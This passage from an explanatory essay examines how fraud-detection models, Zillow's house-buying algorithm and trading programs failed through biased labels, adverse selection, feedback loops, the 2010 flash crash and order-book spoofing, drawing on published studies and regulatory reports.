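A standard correction for unrepresentative samples reduced the number of fraudulent cards found per 100 from 32 to 26 for the model trained on investigators' labels. The correction gives more weight to the kinds of cases that were less likely to enter the sample. Investigators are most likely to check risky payments, so it gave the least weight to the payments that most resembled fraud. The correction did work when the researchers chose labelled payments at random from those above €500, where selection depended only on the payment amount, a recorded feature.

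Frequent retraining helped little without recent labels. In a test with a 15-day delay, a model retrained daily on delayed labels found 24 fraudulent cards per 100, compared with 23 for a model that was never retrained and 38 for the combined method. The first two differed more in the 2013 data, where they found 24 and 20. The researchers also joined non-consecutive months to create ten abrupt changes in the data. After a change, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the combined method and by 12.5% with delayed labels alone.

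All these tests replayed recorded payments. The criminals in the data had been facing the industrial partner's system, not the models under test. The results therefore show how well a model can follow changes in fraud, but not how criminals would react to that model.

### When a bank counts every blocked application as fraud

Fraud is harder to label in bank account applications than in card payments. If a bank refuses an application because it looks fraudulent, it may never find out whether it was right, because the account is never opened. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) report in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* that firms commonly treat such refusals as confirmed frauds when they train the next model. The same practice would have made the lender Monedo's credit model worse, and it does more damage in account applications because fraud is so rare.

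The researchers, some of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, used more than 500,000 online applications to a large retail bank over eight months. About 1% were fraudulent. They allowed each model to block 5% of genuine applications, a typical limit for banks that don't want to lose customers. Out of 10,000 applications, 100 would be fraudulent, and the bank would block 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. It would eventually record 595 applications as fraudulent, made up of the 495 genuine ones it blocked and the 100 real frauds, including those it missed at first. Genuine applications would therefore make up 83% of the recorded frauds.

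In the experiment, the first model trained on three months of correct labels. The researchers then moved forward a month at a time, adding data in which every application blocked by an earlier model counted as fraud. They also used these faulty labels to set the blocking threshold, so a bank doing the same would have believed it was still blocking 5% of genuine applicants. By the fourth round, it was actually blocking 15% of genuine applicants in the younger age group and 30% in the older one, up from about 8% for the older group at the start.

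Setting a separate threshold for each age group should have equalised the two rates, but the gap still widened. Discarding older training data brought the believed error closer to the real error but seemed to increase the difference between the groups. The errors grew even though no criminals were responding to the models being tested.

Pombal and colleagues simulated criminals' adaptation separately. They divided the applications into two artificial groups and added two artificial features that helped to identify fraud in one group. These features were useless in the test data, as if the criminals in that group had learned to avoid them. Of 50 models, the five that would have performed best without adaptation became less accurate and less fair, because they had relied on the artificial features instead of useful patterns in the real ones. Other models did better after the change, so a bank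 that chose the model with the lowest error on past data would have picked the wrong one. The size of the effect depends on the simulation, because the researchers decided how the features would fail.

### Whether fraud moved when controls tightened

Criminals can also move to payments that a model doesn't monitor. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal pays with someone else's card or account, while in authorised push payment fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. Better identity checks make the first kind harder but do little against the second, because the payer is the real account holder.

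European figures are consistent with such a move. Since 2020, payment firms there have had to apply strong customer authentication, which requires payers to prove their identity in more than one way. According to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), this still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, especially on cards, but criminals are increasingly manipulating payers. Total fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. It stayed at about 0.002% of the value of payments, which suggests much of the rise came from growth in payments. But rounding could hide a real change, since a rise from 0.0018% to 0.0022% would look the same.

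British figures separate the two kinds of fraud. LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025* (2026) and *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) give totals from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. The amounts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

| Period | Unauthorised losses | Authorised losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | £703.4 million, down 5% (£37 million) | £576.4 million, up 19% (£92 million) |
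| First half of 2026 | £343.5 million, down 2% (£7 million) | £316 million, up 22% (£57 million) |

UK Finance attributes the fall in unauthorised losses in 2025 to investment in detection and prevention. The Paypers' *UK Finance*, a trade-press summary of the half-year figures, also reports the organisation's view that these controls are pushing criminals towards scams. But if every pound of the fall had moved to authorised fraud, it would explain only about 40% of the increase in authorised losses in 2025 and an eighth of the increase in the first half of 2026, and the rest would be growth. This assumes that unauthorised losses would otherwise have stayed level. If they would have risen, displacement could explain more of the increase.

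Attempted fraud is a better guide than losses to where criminals direct their efforts. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts the unauthorised fraud prevented by banks in 2025 at £1.68 billion, up 11%. Adding the amount stolen implies that attempted unauthorised fraud grew by about 6%, so criminals had not abandoned it. But the figure for prevented fraud depends on banks correctly judging that the payments they blocked were fraudulent, and they may never find out whether some of them were.

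Fraud has also moved in more than one direction. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reports that the number of authorised fraud cases fell by 20% in 2024, while TechRound (2025) reports that card fraud cases rose by 15%. In the first half of 2026, losses from fraudulent remote card purchases fell by 10%, but losses from remote banking fraud, which is also unauthorised, rose by 15%.

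Some of the change was a shift between types of scam. In 2025, losses to impersonation, invoice and chief-executive scams fell to record lows, while losses to purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. Investment scam losses rose by 40% to £221.5 million, accounting for about £63 million of the £92 million increase in authorised losses. It is uncertain when these investment scams began, because victims can take years to recognise them. Some of the losses reported in early 2025 came from scams that began in previous years, according to The Independent's *Investment scams pushing up amount of money being lost to APP fraud* (2025).

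UK Finance says that artificial intelligence has made scams easier to produce, including those that imitate celebrities or a victim's relatives. This is hard to test with its loss figures, because it classifies scams by the story told to the victim rather than the tools the criminal used. A cloned voice could be used in a romance, investment or impersonation scam. Losses to impersonation scams, where false voices and faces might seem most useful, fell by 12% in 2025, though they could have fallen further without AI. In a Barclays survey, 78% of British adults believed that AI had made scams more convincing, but this does not show how many scams used AI.

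Totals like these can't show whether any one bank's model works. If a bank improves its model, criminals might move to a competitor, leaving the national total unchanged. UK Finance also counts each defrauded card or account separately and leaves out failed attempts, so the number of cases is not the number of victims. It revises old figures too. Which? gave total losses for 2024 as £1.17 billion, but a 4% rise to £1.28 billion in 2025 implies a 2024 total of about £1.23 billion. To measure the effect of a new control, a bank could introduce it for a random group of customers first, then compare their losses from every kind of fraud with those of other customers.

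### Better labels and other defences

Randomly reviewing payments that the model did not flag can reveal fraud it misses, but it leaves fewer checks for alerts, where investigators would find more fraud. Suppose an issuer uses 5 of its 100 daily checks on randomly chosen payments. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, those checks would find one fraud every 100 days. If used on alerts, they could find up to two fraudulent cards a day, at the rate Dal Pozzolo and colleagues achieved with their combined method. They also concluded that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine.

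An issuer can make random review more useful by sampling more heavily from payments just below the alert threshold. If it records each payment's chance of selection, it can correct for the uneven sampling when it retrains its model. Cardholders will eventually report many frauds anyway, so the main benefits are finding fraud sooner and estimating how much goes unreported. Employing more investigators would also help. In the 2013 data, raising daily checks from 100 to 300 increased detection from 40% to 48% of the fraudulent cards that investigators could have found.

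Blocked payments and applications need a different remedy, because the bank won't learn from complaints that they were genuine. It can ask a random sample of refused customers for further proof of identity and record the results, much as a lender might approve some applicants at random. It can also mark the remaining refusals as unknown instead of fraudulent, which would avoid the mislabelling that Pombal and colleagues studied.

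Phoning the customer gives much less reliable labels for authorised fraud. A customer who believes an investment scam will confirm that the payment is genuine, and the bank may record it as genuine until the customer discovers the fraud. Banks therefore need information beyond the payment itself. UK Finance reports that, in a test, sharing intelligence with a large online platform increased the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. British banks also train branch staff to recognise customers who may be acting under a criminal's influence and to call the police. UK Finance credits this scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025.

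Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud for up to £85,000. Banks therefore have a stronger financial reason to look for scams, unlike the mortgage lenders who sold their loans. But reimbursement does not recover the money from the criminals, and losses to authorised fraud have continued to rise.

Evidence on how well technical defences work in practice is limited. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in financial AI, notes that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks rather than under real operating conditions. In the experiments by Dalvi and colleagues and by Pombal and colleagues, for example, the researchers themselves decided how the criminals would adapt.

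## Zillow's automated house buying

A homeowner can profit from a model's mistake more easily than a fraudster, who has to disguise a payment. If the model offers too much for a house, the owner only has to accept. Zillow, an American company best known for its property website, faced this risk in its house-buying service, Zillow Offers. It closed the service in November 2021, after paying more for thousands of houses than it expected to sell them for.

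Companies that buy houses this way are called iBuyers, and Zillow's rivals included Opendoor, Offerpad and Redfin. An owner asks for an offer online, and a model estimates the house's value from its recorded features and recent sales nearby. The iBuyer makes a cash offer within hours. If the owner accepts, the company buys the house, makes any repairs and lists it for sale in the ordinary way. The owner pays a fee and avoids a sale that would typically take about three months.

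### Growth and closure in 2021

Zillow Offers bought about 3,800 houses in the second quarter of 2021, according to Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint*. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so its inventory grew by more than 6,600 houses.

In its third-quarter results, Zillow Group (2021) reported $1.17 billion in revenue from Zillow Offers, up from $186 million a year earlier, when the pandemic had disrupted buying and selling. It also wrote down its houses by $304 million, because it had bought houses that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had yet to buy. The company still had about 8,200 houses under contract, according to RISMedia (2021).

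The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each house bought in the quarter, or 8% of Zillow's average sale price of $387,000. The true overpayment was probably smaller, because accounting rules require a company to deduct expected selling costs from the value of its unsold houses and don't let it offset expected losses on some houses with expected gains on others.

The Homes segment, which consisted almost entirely of Zillow Offers, lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, or 36% of its revenue. Without the write-down, the loss would have been about 10% of revenue. The segment was already unprofitable in the first half of the year, when it lost $118 million, or 8% of revenue.

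Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said far exceeded what the company had anticipated. Zillow also said that house buying would be consistently profitable only on a large scale. Growing to that scale would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile, according to a company statement reproduced in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. The company planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce.

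### How accurate estimates can lose money

An iBuyer can overpay even if its model is right on average. Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5% of a house's true value. The iBuyer offers 3% less than the estimate. Owners know the true value of their houses because they know about faults that the model can't detect, such as a damp basement or noisy neighbours. To avoid a slow sale, they will accept any offer no more than 3% below that value.

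If the estimate is exactly right, the offer is 3% below the true value and the owner accepts. Owners also accept if the estimate is too high and refuse if it is too low. The iBuyer therefore buys half the houses, and on average it has overestimated their value by 4%, the mean of the upper half of this bell curve. After the 3% discount, it pays 1% more than they are worth. On a $300,000 house, it expected to pay $9,000 less than the true value but pays about $3,000 more. This is adverse selection, which can also affect a lender when safer borrowers turn down its high interest rate.

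In general, let σ be the standard deviation of the errors, d the discount and s the most an owner will give up for a quick sale. An owner accepts if the error is at least d − s. With t = (d − s)/σ, the average error on the houses bought is

σ × φ(t)/(1 − Φ(t))

where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ(t) is the share of the curve below t. Subtracting d gives the average overpayment.

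| Case | Owners who accept | Average error on houses bought | Average price paid, compared with true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | +4.0% | 1.0% above |
| Errors half as large | 50% | +2.0% | 1.0% below |
| Discount doubled to 6% | 27% | +6.1% | 0.1% above |
| Owners will give up only 1% for speed | 34% | +5.3% | 2.3% above |
| No discount | 73% | +2.3% | 2.3% above |

When an iBuyer lowers its offers, the owners of the better houses drop out, so the average overpayment falls by less than the offers do. Doubling the discount, for example, cuts the offer for every house by three percentage points but reduces the average overpayment by less than one point. A fast market makes the problem worse because owners who can sell quickly anyway have less reason to accept a discount.

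The usual tests would not reveal the loss. The average error across all houses is zero, because the iBuyer's estimates were 4% too high for the houses it bought and 4% too low for the houses whose owners refused. Even if the iBuyer checked only the houses it bought, the root-mean-square error in the original example would still be 5%, the same as in the historical data. It would have to average the signed errors on those houses to detect the overestimate.

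### Which houses iBuyers choose

In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (2020), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues looked for signs of adverse selection in sales from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta. They first fitted a pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers entered these markets, to find out which kinds of houses were hard to value from recorded features. Houses on large plots were among the hardest, perhaps because their potential for further building varies so much.

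The iBuyers mostly bought fairly new houses on modest plots for between $100,000 and $250,000. They bought none of the quarter of houses that were hardest to price, and among the houses they bought, they earned the least on those that were harder to price. They also avoided houses with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months, although the owners of such houses seem to have the most to gain from a quick sale. An iBuyer's house stands empty until it sells, and a leaking roof can go unnoticed for longer when nobody lives there.

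On average, iBuyers paid 3.6% (about $9,000) less than other buyers for similar houses. They resold the houses for about 1.6% more than other sellers got, which gave them a spread of about 5% before repairs, financing, staff and taxes. The higher resale price suggests that the houses were not much worse than their recorded features implied. In those years, iBuyers seem to have limited adverse selection by choosing houses that were easy to value.

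A slower valuation could uncover more faults, but sellers come to iBuyers for speed. Buchak and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated housing market fitted to the data. An iBuyer that took 15 days to complete a purchase had about 5% of the market. Taking another 10 days cut its share to below 1%, even if its valuations stayed as accurate. If it kept its speed but valued houses much less accurately, its share fell below 2%. Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just over 5% can be enough to collapse an iBuyer's market share.

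When houses in the simulation normally sold in about 30 days, the iBuyer's share fell almost to zero, and about 80% of the houses it bought and had judged to be in good condition needed repairs. Real markets sped up similarly before Zillow's exit. In June 2021, the typical listing found a buyer in less than 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues argue that iBuyers should have bought fewer houses in these conditions, but Zillow bought more.

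### How the Zestimate influences prices

Zillow also publishes an estimate of the value of most American homes, called the Zestimate. Sellers can use it to choose an asking price, and Zillow then uses asking prices and sale prices to update its estimates. An estimate that is too high could therefore help raise the prices that later seem to confirm it. Similarly, a lender that estimates a high risk of default can charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

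Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, tested this with data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, collected roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. They used three changes that Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019, which suddenly raised the estimates for some kinds of homes relative to others, although the homes had not changed. Simply comparing estimates with asking prices would prove little, because a good kitchen can raise both. If sellers did not also revise their own views of the same features when the algorithm changed, any matching change in asking prices came from the Zestimate.

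A 1% higher Zestimate before listing led to a 0.73% higher asking price, or 0.58% when the researchers used only homes listed within about a month of an algorithm change. For a given asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.08%. This second effect is much less certain, because the estimate uses only 1,059 sales and has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. The researchers also confirmed that asking prices feed back into Zestimates, which moved closer to the asking price soon after a home went on the market.

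Errors in this loop fade because each step passes on only part of them, the same condition that makes a lender's repeated retraining converge. Even if Zillow based new estimates entirely on asking prices, a 10% error would shrink to 7.3% after one round and about 2% after five. In practice Zillow also uses sale prices, which respond much less to the Zestimate. Averaging over comparable homes also removes many random errors, but not an error that affects all the homes.

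To test the effect of a shared error, Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparable homes and raised their Zestimates by an average of 20%. Asking and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. The researchers call such disturbances short-lived, but iBuyers typically held a house for only about 100 days, so one that relied on similar estimates could buy and resell many houses before the error disappeared.

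Fu and colleagues then looked for lasting errors in real data on homes that were already for sale when the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. After allowing for differences between homes and neighbourhoods, they identified areas where sale prices had been unexpectedly high or low relative to asking prices. If the Zestimate had amplified these disturbances, the gap between the areas would have persisted or grown, but it disappeared within a few months. This supports the simulation, although the test concerned shocks to buyers' demand rather than mistakes in the algorithm.

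The loop can also make estimates look more accurate than they are. If a Zestimate is 10% too high and raises the sale price by 0.8%, Zillow will record an error of about 9%. The asking price has a larger effect on measured accuracy. In March 2022, Zillow reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. An iBuyer usually has to value a house before the owner has set an asking price, so the 6.9% error better reflects how hard its task is, although the company can get extra information from the owner.

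### Which explanation fits the closure

Zillow lost money even though house prices were still rising in most American markets during 2021. An iBuyer has to predict what a house will sell for several months later, and it can overpay if prices rise more slowly than it expects. Suppose it expects a 6% rise before resale and raises its offer accordingly. If prices rise by only 2%, the house will sell for about 4% less than it expected. Barton's explanation is consistent with this kind of error. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, Ali Wolf, an economist at the housing research firm Zonda, also blamed the pandemic for making house-price models unreliable. This would mainly be drift unrelated to Zillow's own model.

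Buchak and colleagues consider adverse selection a likely cause because houses were selling so quickly and prices had become harder to predict. But they had no data on Zillow's 2021 purchases, and they decline to speculate on why it expanded so fast. Their simulation also suggests that hidden faults alone would have caused much smaller losses, since it matched the earlier data with a repair cost of only about $1,500 per faulty house. Even if accounting rules explained half of Zillow's write-down, the remaining $16,000 per house would be about ten times as much. Adverse selection could have been more severe in 2021, when owners and their agents may have noticed changes in local prices before the model reflected them.

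Zillow's Homes revenue was about $260 million below forecast, and the company attributed most of the shortfall to a lack of capacity to renovate and resell houses. It had already paused buying because of a backlog, according to WRAL TechWire. But a delayed sale mainly moves revenue into a later quarter, and interest costs for the whole Homes segment were only $16 million. Delays could have added to the write-down by forcing Zillow to predict prices further ahead. They don't explain why the company also expected losses on houses it had not yet bought.

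Zillow could also have deliberately raised its offers to reach the scale it needed, which is consistent with the growth in purchases. In the worked example, removing the discount increases the share of owners who accept from 50% to 73%, while a faster market reduces it to 34%. But a model that overestimated every house by 3% would have the same effect as removing the discount, and Zillow could also have bought more houses by making more offers. Its results don't show how its offers compared with its model's estimates.

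Opendoor faced the same national market and kept buying houses after Zillow stopped, although its net losses have generally been about 5–15% of revenue, according to Columbia Business School. Zillow's Homes segment was losing money at a similar rate in the first half of 2021, before the write-down. Buchak and colleagues report that other iBuyers seem to have reduced their purchases in late 2021, so Zillow's rapid expansion may have made its mistakes more costly. Opendoor's continued buying does not show that the business model was sound, and Redfin closed its own house-buying service in 2022.

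The public evidence best supports the explanation that Zillow overpaid for many houses while expanding rapidly. Adverse selection probably contributed, but its effect hasn't been measured. The evidence also can't show how much of the overpayment came from mistaken forecasts and how much from a decision to bid more.

Zillow could use its own records to investigate why it overpaid. An iBuyer can often find out what a house sold for after the owner refused its offer, whereas a lender can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If Zillow's estimates were equally too high for the houses it bought and the houses it failed to buy, the main problem was forecasting. If they were too high only for the houses it bought, the problem was adverse selection. Comparing the offers with the estimates would show whether the company had deliberately paid more than its model recommended.

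## The flash crash of May 2010 and the deception of trading algorithms

Zillow's mistakes took months to show, but trading programs can disrupt a market much faster. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The program at the centre of this "flash crash" followed a simple fixed rule rather than a learned model, but the rule depended on market data that the program's own trades were changing.

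### Order books and price impact

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of unfilled orders to buy and sell at stated prices. Someone who wants to sell at once trades with the highest buy order, then the next highest, until they have sold the whole amount. Market makers keep orders on both sides of the book and earn the small gap between their buying and selling prices. They try to resell contracts quickly, because a fall in price while they hold one can cost them more than they earn from the gap.

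Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price, and it depends on how many orders are waiting. Suppose prices move in steps of 0.25 and there are buy orders for 100 contracts at every step. A sale of 250 contracts uses up the orders at the first two steps and half of those at the third, so the best remaining buy price is 0.5 lower. If there are buy orders for only 10 contracts at each step, the same sale uses up the orders at 25 steps and the best buy price falls by 6.25.

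### A selling programme that set its pace by volume

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall in the market. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Most of the figures below come from the edited summary of that report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

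At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The joint report does not name the company, but press accounts widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Within the previous year the company had sold at least as many contracts using manual orders and several programs that took price, time and volume into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the 75,000 sold on 6 May.

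Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, less than the company was about to sell.

Trading volume is often a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb, since a busy market usually has plenty of buyers, but it also includes trades between people who don't intend to keep what they buy. The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms that use software to trade huge numbers of contracts and hold each for a very short time, and other intermediaries. They soon wanted to sell, and because there were few lasting buyers, they sold largely to one another. Each of these trades raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

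| Time on 6 May | High-frequency traders | Price and buy orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Build up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts | Prices fall as the sale begins |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Sell about 2,000 contracts to cut their holding, while trading nearly 140,000 | Price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holding | Price falls by another 1.7%, and buy orders shrink to about $58 million |
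| 2:45:28 | Exchange stops trading for five seconds | Price then steadies and begins to recover |

An invented market shows how strong this loop can become. Other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. If every contract it sells goes straight to a lasting buyer, its sales settle at about 2,000 a minute. If fast traders pass each contract on five more times within the minute, its sales settle at about 3,900. With h extra trades per contract, the rule is

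sales(next) = 0.09 × [20,000 + (1 + h) × sales]

Sales grow without limit once 0.09 × (1 + h) is greater than 1, which happens when h, the number of extra trades, is just over ten. A similar condition determines whether a lender's repeated retraining settles down. The published totals don't show how many of the fast traders' deals began with the program, so they aren't enough to estimate h for the real market.

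The five-second pause came from an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Some of the selling pressure eased in that time, and buyers came back. E-mini prices, which had fallen 5.1% since 2:32, rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

### How the crash reached individual shares

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from futures to shares. They bought the cheap E-minis and sold either the underlying shares or a fund that tracks the index, which pushed their prices down too.

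The sudden fall then triggered safeguards at many trading firms, which had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far. The pause gave staff time to work out whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades and whether some disaster had occurred that they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms came back with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant number left the market altogether. Stopping was prudent for any one firm, but because many stopped together, there was almost nobody left to trade with.

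Some orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder orders far from the market price that market makers use to satisfy a duty to quote at all times. A few shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors, some of whom had left instructions to sell if the price fell. The exchanges later cancelled the trades. More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price.

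### Whether fast traders caused the crash

In *The Flash Crash* (2010, revised 2014), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. Of the 15,422 accounts that traded on the day of the crash, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders and 179 as market makers. Both groups traded heavily while keeping small net holdings, but the high-frequency traders traded far more often, accounting for 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May.

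The two groups reacted to price changes in opposite ways. On the earlier days, the fast traders together bought about 32 more contracts in seconds when the price rose by one step than in seconds when it didn't move, while market makers bought about 14 fewer. Market makers therefore tended to buy as the price fell and sell the contracts a few seconds later, sometimes at a loss. The fast traders traded in the same direction as the price change, often before it happened, and were much more likely than market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before it changed.

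Kirilenko and colleagues found almost no statistically significant change in how the fast traders managed their holdings as prices fell. Their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the day of the crash does not stand out on a chart of it. They conclude that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In a calm market, taking the last contracts at a price only speeds up a small movement by a few milliseconds. When orders are scarce and most people are selling, the same trading uses up the remaining buy orders sooner. A firm that tested its program on the three previous days would have seen the same behaviour without any crash.

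The intermediaries also could not have absorbed the selling by holding on to their contracts as usual. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors reducing their positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The gap of 30,000 was about five times the largest position that fast traders and market makers normally held together. Other traders, including arbitrageurs, bought most of the remaining contracts, but only at much lower prices.

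These findings are hard to check because the data are confidential and the CFTC shut off academic access to them after the first results came out. The joint report also drew on the first version of the paper for its account of what triggered the crash, so the two sources do not independently confirm each other.

### The exchange operator's objection

CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, disputed the emphasis on the selling program in a statement on 1 October 2010. It said the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume. The program had split the sale into small orders, kept to less than 9% of the volume while it ran, and sold more than half of the contracts while the price was rising.

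The regulators' figures show that fast selling was not enough to make the price fall once buyers had returned. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, roughly 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51 p.m., roughly 7,000 a minute, as prices recovered.

The comparison with the whole day's volume is less convincing, because much of that volume was contracts passing between intermediaries, which is also what misled the program. A better comparison is with lasting demand. Without the 35,000 contracts, other investors would have sold about 45,000 net in those 13 minutes, slightly less than the 50,000 that buyers took. This suggests that the sale was large enough to matter in a market where buy orders had already thinned out, though the crash might still have happened without it, since some of those buyers may have come only because prices were falling.

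Both sides agreed that conditions were bad before the sale began. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad news from Europe, high volatility and a shortage of buyers. The program's rule was dangerous in those conditions because it did not account for them. A minimum price could have slowed the sale as the market weakened.

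### Spoofing and the Sarao case

Unlike the mutual-fund company, which did not intend to mislead anyone, a spoofer places orders and cancels them before they trade to make others misread supply or demand.

Many trading programs use waiting orders to forecast the next price movement. A simple measure is the imbalance of the book:

(contracts on buy orders − contracts on sell orders) / total contracts on both

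With 500 contracts on each side, the imbalance is zero. If a spoofer adds sell orders for 1,500 contracts slightly above the current price, the imbalance falls to −0.6. A program that has learned from past data to expect falling prices after such readings will sell or withdraw its buy orders. The price drops, and the spoofer buys and then cancels the false orders. Loan applicants exploit the same weakness when they pay down a credit card for a week. Apart from punishment, the spoofer's main risk is that someone trades with a false order before it is cancelled.

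Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He used a program that placed several large sell orders at once, each a little above the market price, and moved them whenever the price moved, so that other traders could see them but rarely trade with them. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty in Chicago to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to forfeit $12.8 million. In January 2020 the court sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

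Neither criminal charge required prosecutors to prove that he helped cause the flash crash. The CFTC did allege this when it sued him in April 2015. According to its complaint, he had run his program for more than two hours before the sharp fall on 6 May 2010, with close to $200 million of sell orders, and had contributed to an order-book imbalance that helped bring about the crash.

The claim is plausible up to a point, because false sell orders can discourage buyers and the E-mini was short of buyers that afternoon. But the timing makes a larger role less likely, since Sarao cancelled his orders at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall, according to the criminal complaint. He had also used similar orders on many other days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined detailed market data in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) and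 judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the regulators' original account, which attributed the crash to a large, badly timed sale in a fragile market. The available evidence therefore supports at most a minor role for Sarao, as one of several traders whose orders weakened the market before the fall.

### What spoofing does in a simulated market

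Real order books rarely show how prices would have moved without a spoofer. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman (2017) built a simulated market where they could run the same trading with and without a spoofer. Some of their traders ignored the order book and set prices from their own estimate of an asset's worth. Others learned from the book through heuristic belief learning, which uses the outcomes of recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at a given price will trade.

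A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the learning works and why a spoofer can exploit it. A buyer who values an asset at 105 is choosing between bids of 100 and 102. For each price, the buyer counts the recent orders that suggest such a bid would succeed, which are offers to sell and successful bids at that price or lower. The buyer also counts the recent failed bids at that price or higher. The buyer then estimates the chance of trading by dividing the first count by the sum of the two.

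| Bid | Signs of success | Failed bids | Chance of trading | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 4 | 75% | 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 |
| 102 | 19 | 1 | 95% | 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 |
| 100, after 20 false bids at 100 | 12 | 24 | 33% | 0.33 × 5 = 1.67 |

The buyer would normally bid 100. Once a spoofer has placed 20 false bids at 100, just below the best genuine bid, a bid of 100 seems unlikely to succeed, so the buyer bids 102. Sellers who learn in the same way see more demand and raise their asking prices. A spoofer who bought the asset beforehand can then sell it at a higher price.

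Wang and Wellman found that in markets without a spoofer, learning from the order book was generally profitable, so many traders adopted it. When a spoofer was present, prices moved the way the spoofer wanted, and the traders' total gains from trade generally fell. Some of this loss is waste rather than a transfer to the spoofer, because a false price can prevent a trade that would have benefited both sides or cause one that shouldn't have happened.

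The researchers then let traders respond to the spoofer. They simulated many mixtures of strategies and looked for approximate equilibria, in which no trader could gain noticeably by switching strategies. Fewer traders used the order book when a spoofer was present, but in most of the markets some still did. A trader who ignores the book is protected from false orders but loses the information in genuine orders. As long as that information is worth more than the losses from deception, some traders will keep using the book and the market will remain vulnerable to spoofing.

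In *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (2018), Wang, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Wellman later tested an exchange that hides the orders closest to the current price. This makes spoofing harder but also deprives honest traders of useful information, so it helped only in some of the simulated markets. The lenders that keep their scoring rules secret face a similar trade-off.

All these results depend on the strategies the researchers gave the traders. Real firms can use other signals, such as how long an order stays on the book. The simulations explain why spoofing can survive even when traders know about it, but they don't show how much it harms real markets.

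### Fabricated news and language-model traders

Some trading programs read news as well as prices, so false reports can also deceive them. In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. The share of the selling that came from programs is unknown.

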